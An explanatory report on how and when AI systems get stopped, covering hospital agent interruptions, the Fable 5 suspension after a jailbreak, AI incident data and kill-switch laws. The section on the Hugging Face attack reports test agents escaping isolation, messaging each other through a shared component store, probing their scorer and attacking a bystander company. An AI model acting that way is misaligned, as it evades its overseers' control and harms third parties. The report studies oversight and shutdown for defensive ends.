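| Leave both orders inactive and alert a nurse | Whatever a doctor then decides | Nobody can decide before the dose is due |

If the security team no longer trusts the agent, a person or a simple fixed program should finish or reverse the job. That requires a separate account the agent can't use and a record of pending steps the agent can't alter. The hospital must also inform the people affected. The nurse needs to know which patient has lost which medicine and when the next dose is due, so a notice that "the AI service is unavailable" would not help.

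Some actions, such as giving an injection or sending an email that the recipient has already read, cannot be undone, so the operator can only warn people and limit further harm.

The hospital can also make the task safer to interrupt. If the agent placed the new order before cancelling the old one, an interruption could leave both active, and the patient might bleed after receiving two blood thinners. It would be safer for the agent to place the new order on hold, cancel the old one and then activate the new one. An interruption would then leave a held order in the pharmacy's system, and the pharmacy could set an alarm for any order held longer than a few minutes.

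The number of patients affected depends on how widely the stop applies. Suppose each hospital makes 600 such changes a day, evenly spread, with a 20-second gap between cancelling one order and placing the next. On average, 0.14 patients per hospital are in that gap at any moment, so a stop at one hospital will usually affect nobody. If 1,000 hospitals use the same model and its provider switches it off without warning, about 140 patients will have had their old order cancelled and no new one placed.

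Stopping an AI agent abruptly can be the best choice. If an agent is deleting allergy records across a hospital, each extra minute it runs could endanger more patients than one medical order left missing by a sudden stop. As in the staged shutdown of a chemical plant, the operator has to weigh the danger of continuing against the danger of stopping suddenly.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

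The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes it as built for long-running agent work and available through several cloud platforms at launch. Its safeguards sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

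At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

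American customers therefore lost a service that the directive allowed them to keep. A control that separated users by nationality would have prevented this, but the company would have had to collect proof of nationality from millions of people.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards. Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found it. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak demonstration exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. But the government has not published the directive, so outsiders depend largely on Anthropic's account, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in playing down the risk.

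Users of Anthropic's own products were disrupted less than developers whose software called Fable 5 directly. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, Fable 5 sessions already in progress ended in errors, and requests from outside software failed. New sessions in Anthropic's products switched to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, an older model. An agent calling Fable 5 directly would have stopped partway through its task unless its developer had programmed an alternative.

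Other reported effects were modest. A British minister said the suspension had affected customers in the United States and Britain. *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*, an article on the minor news site Happy Mag, reports that customers who had upgraded after 9 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by a set date.

None of these accounts describes an injury or the failure of an essential service. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. The same notice a year later might have done far more damage. The accounts also don't measure how losing Mythos 5 affected cyber-defenders or the people whose systems they protect.

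Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated jailbreak. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, nearly 19 days after the directive. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected partners. Perez believes most AI rules neglect this kind of conditional reopening, since they rarely specify what evidence should allow a system to restart.

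### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and some broke out onto the open internet. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to an independent investigation that Perez cites, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), written soon after OpenAI's disclosure, describes a single rogue agent, but later investigations replaced that account.

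Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test. Its staff and security software detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. They didn't need OpenAI's cooperation because they controlled the connected service and could block access to it themselves.

That defence protected Hugging Face but gave it no way to stop the agents elsewhere. Hugging Face did not know which company to ask to shut them down until OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. A smaller organisation might not have detected the attack.

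The agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Perez notes that his list of stopping points omits such channels. Cutting the connection between agents could break up a coordinated attack, though each agent might continue alone.

### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez asks four questions about any stop: what can technically be stopped, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. Hugging Face had the authority and the means to protect itself, but it lacked the knowledge to stop the agents at their source.

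Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out what happens in practice. A snapshot from May 2026 contained 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. He resolved their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand, deciding some hard cases himself. Removing 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part left 1,213.

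In 972 of these, or about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The 80% figure doesn't mean that people tried to stop these systems and failed. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counted the incident as having no stop. The database also contains mainly reported failures, so it probably misses many cases in which someone prevented harm.

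Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, he judged that a stop was possible but something was missing, which was legal or institutional in 506 cases and technical in 126. He classed none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop even in principle, which suggests that he set a low bar for calling a stop possible.

The pattern differs for harms most like those caused by cars and machines. When the harm was physical, the missing element was technical in 51 cases and legal in 13. When the system acted with substantial autonomy, the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, too few to support firm conclusions about software.

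The language models' judgements add further uncertainty. They agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but most incidents had no stop, so they could often agree by chance. Perez reports Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement and *pₑ* is the rate expected by chance. With *pₒ* at 0.80 and *κ* at 0.46, *pₑ* is about 0.63, so much of the agreement could have arisen by chance. The models agreed in 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and *κ* was only 0.32. The count of missing stops is therefore less reliable than the finding that most incidents had no stop.

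Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and reclassified five. He had chosen hard cases, so this doesn't imply that a fifth of the whole dataset is wrong. The split between legal and technical gaps also depends on his decision to classify deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as a legal problem. He did not classify incidents by whether the stop itself hurt anyone, so the study can't show how often stopping AI transfers risk to bystanders.

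### What AI laws require

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service or to make stopping possible: one each from the European Union, California and Vietnam, and two each from China and South Korea. He counts such requirements broadly, including the Californian law's rule that a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-made content.

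Only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and one of the Korean laws apply to stopping a system while it is running. Even fewer laws require warnings to people who rely on a service, though China's 2026 rules for human-like AI services require companies to notify users before ending one.

The table compares the European rule with two American proposals, California's SB 1047 and U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

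| | EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Adopted, but not yet in application | Vetoed in September 2024 | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Required ability | A human overseer can halt a high-risk system "in a safe state" | The developer can shut down training, the model and versions it controls | The company can stop the model, end access or suspend particular users |
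| Who decides to stop | The overseer | The developer | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after a serious incident |
| Protection for people who rely on the system | The Act doesn't define "safe state" | The developer must consider disruption to critical infrastructure | The Secretary must consider that risk when writing the rules, and the company must notify users of an order |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The provider has to build in a way to stop the system, and the organisation using it has to assign people to oversee it. If that organisation has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend its own use and inform the provider and the authorities. Nobody has to confirm that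 the system has stopped, and no public authority may order the overseer to stop it.

Article 14 would help the hospital patient only if "safe state" covered the people affected as well as the agent. The designers would then have to prevent the missed dose. If the term meant only that the agent had stopped acting, the agent could halt between the two orders and still comply.

SB 1047 came closer to recognising such harm because it would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. But it would not have required them to provide a substitute, and they could not have shut down copies outside their control.

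The Kill Switch bill would initially cover AI systems whose computing power cost more than $100 million, run by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. The Secretary would have to consider gradual measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which government auditors would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and ignoring it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

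TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill. The bill's text is dated 13 July and OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, so the attack can't have been the original motive if the lawmakers learned of it from OpenAI. It's unclear whether the bill would cover a similar attack, because the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". The attack began in such a test, but the agents then left the test environment and attacked a real company. Limiting the exclusion to harm that stays inside the test would remove the doubt.

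The bill would probably not have authorised the Fable 5 suspension on the facts Anthropic describes. The government could use the emergency power only after a serious incident, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people. A newly discovered jailbreak might not qualify. Waiting for an incident protects customers from unnecessary shutdowns, but people may be hurt before the government can act.

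No law in Perez's survey requires all the companies behind an agent to stop it together. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, security firms and internet registries formed a voluntary coalition that could not compel its members to act. Perez proposes a binding plan, agreed before an agent is deployed, and an emergency power to order cloud companies and other infrastructure firms to act. Orders would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire after a short time and state the conditions for restarting. These safeguards would address much of Anthropic's complaint, though preparing the reasons could delay an urgent stop.

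### The cost of a service that works without AI

People who depend on an AI service need a replacement while it is stopped. An earlier model is often the cheapest one. When Fable 5 became unavailable, Opus 4.8 served as a replacement because the directive didn't cover Anthropic's other models. But an older model may share the newer one's flaws, and it won't help if the provider's whole network fails or the government suspends everything the company sells.

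Staff, paper records or simple fixed software can provide a more independent fallback, but they cost more. If the hospital makes 600 medicine changes a day and each takes a person six minutes, the work takes 60 hours a day, or eight people working 7.5-hour shifts. If only one change in ten is urgent, one person can handle the urgent ones in six hours. That would be enough for a one-day outage, but in one lasting 19 days, like the Fable 5 suspension, more than 10,000 less urgent changes would build up. The hospital would therefore also need a way to bring in more staff.

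A rough test is whether the fallback prevents more harm than it costs:

*q* × *H* > *C*

Here *q* is the expected number of outages a year, *H* is the harm the fallback would prevent in each outage, and *C* is the fallback's yearly cost. If standby cover costs £60,000 a year and the hospital expects an outage every five years, the fallback must prevent more than £300,000 of harm per outage. A large hospital might easily meet that test. An advertising agency that uses agents to draft slogans probably would not, since its clients can wait.

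Manual work can also cause harm. Suppose hospital staff make one serious error in 500 changes and the agent makes one in 2,000. Over 19 days, staff handling 60 urgent changes a day would make about 2.3 serious errors, compared with 0.6 for the agent. Manual work still seems better than leaving 1,140 urgent changes undone. Staff who rarely do the work may become slower and less accurate, so the hospital could have them handle a small share of changes every day. This costs more in normal times but keeps staff ready to take over.

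Some services need physical reserves instead of extra staff. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. After the agent was stopped, the plants' output would take days to recover. People would need stored water or another source in the meantime, and reservoirs take years to build. Water supplies can also fail this way without any AI, as when Israel lost most of its desalination capacity to a bacterial bloom in September 2026.

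A fallback also makes it easier to stop a dangerous system in time. An official who expects a shutdown to leave patients without medicine may hesitate while the agent does more damage. But operators pay for the fallback and patients receive much of the benefit, so operators may provide inadequate fallbacks unless a law or contract requires more. Limiting that requirement to services whose interruption could injure someone would spare most businesses the expense.
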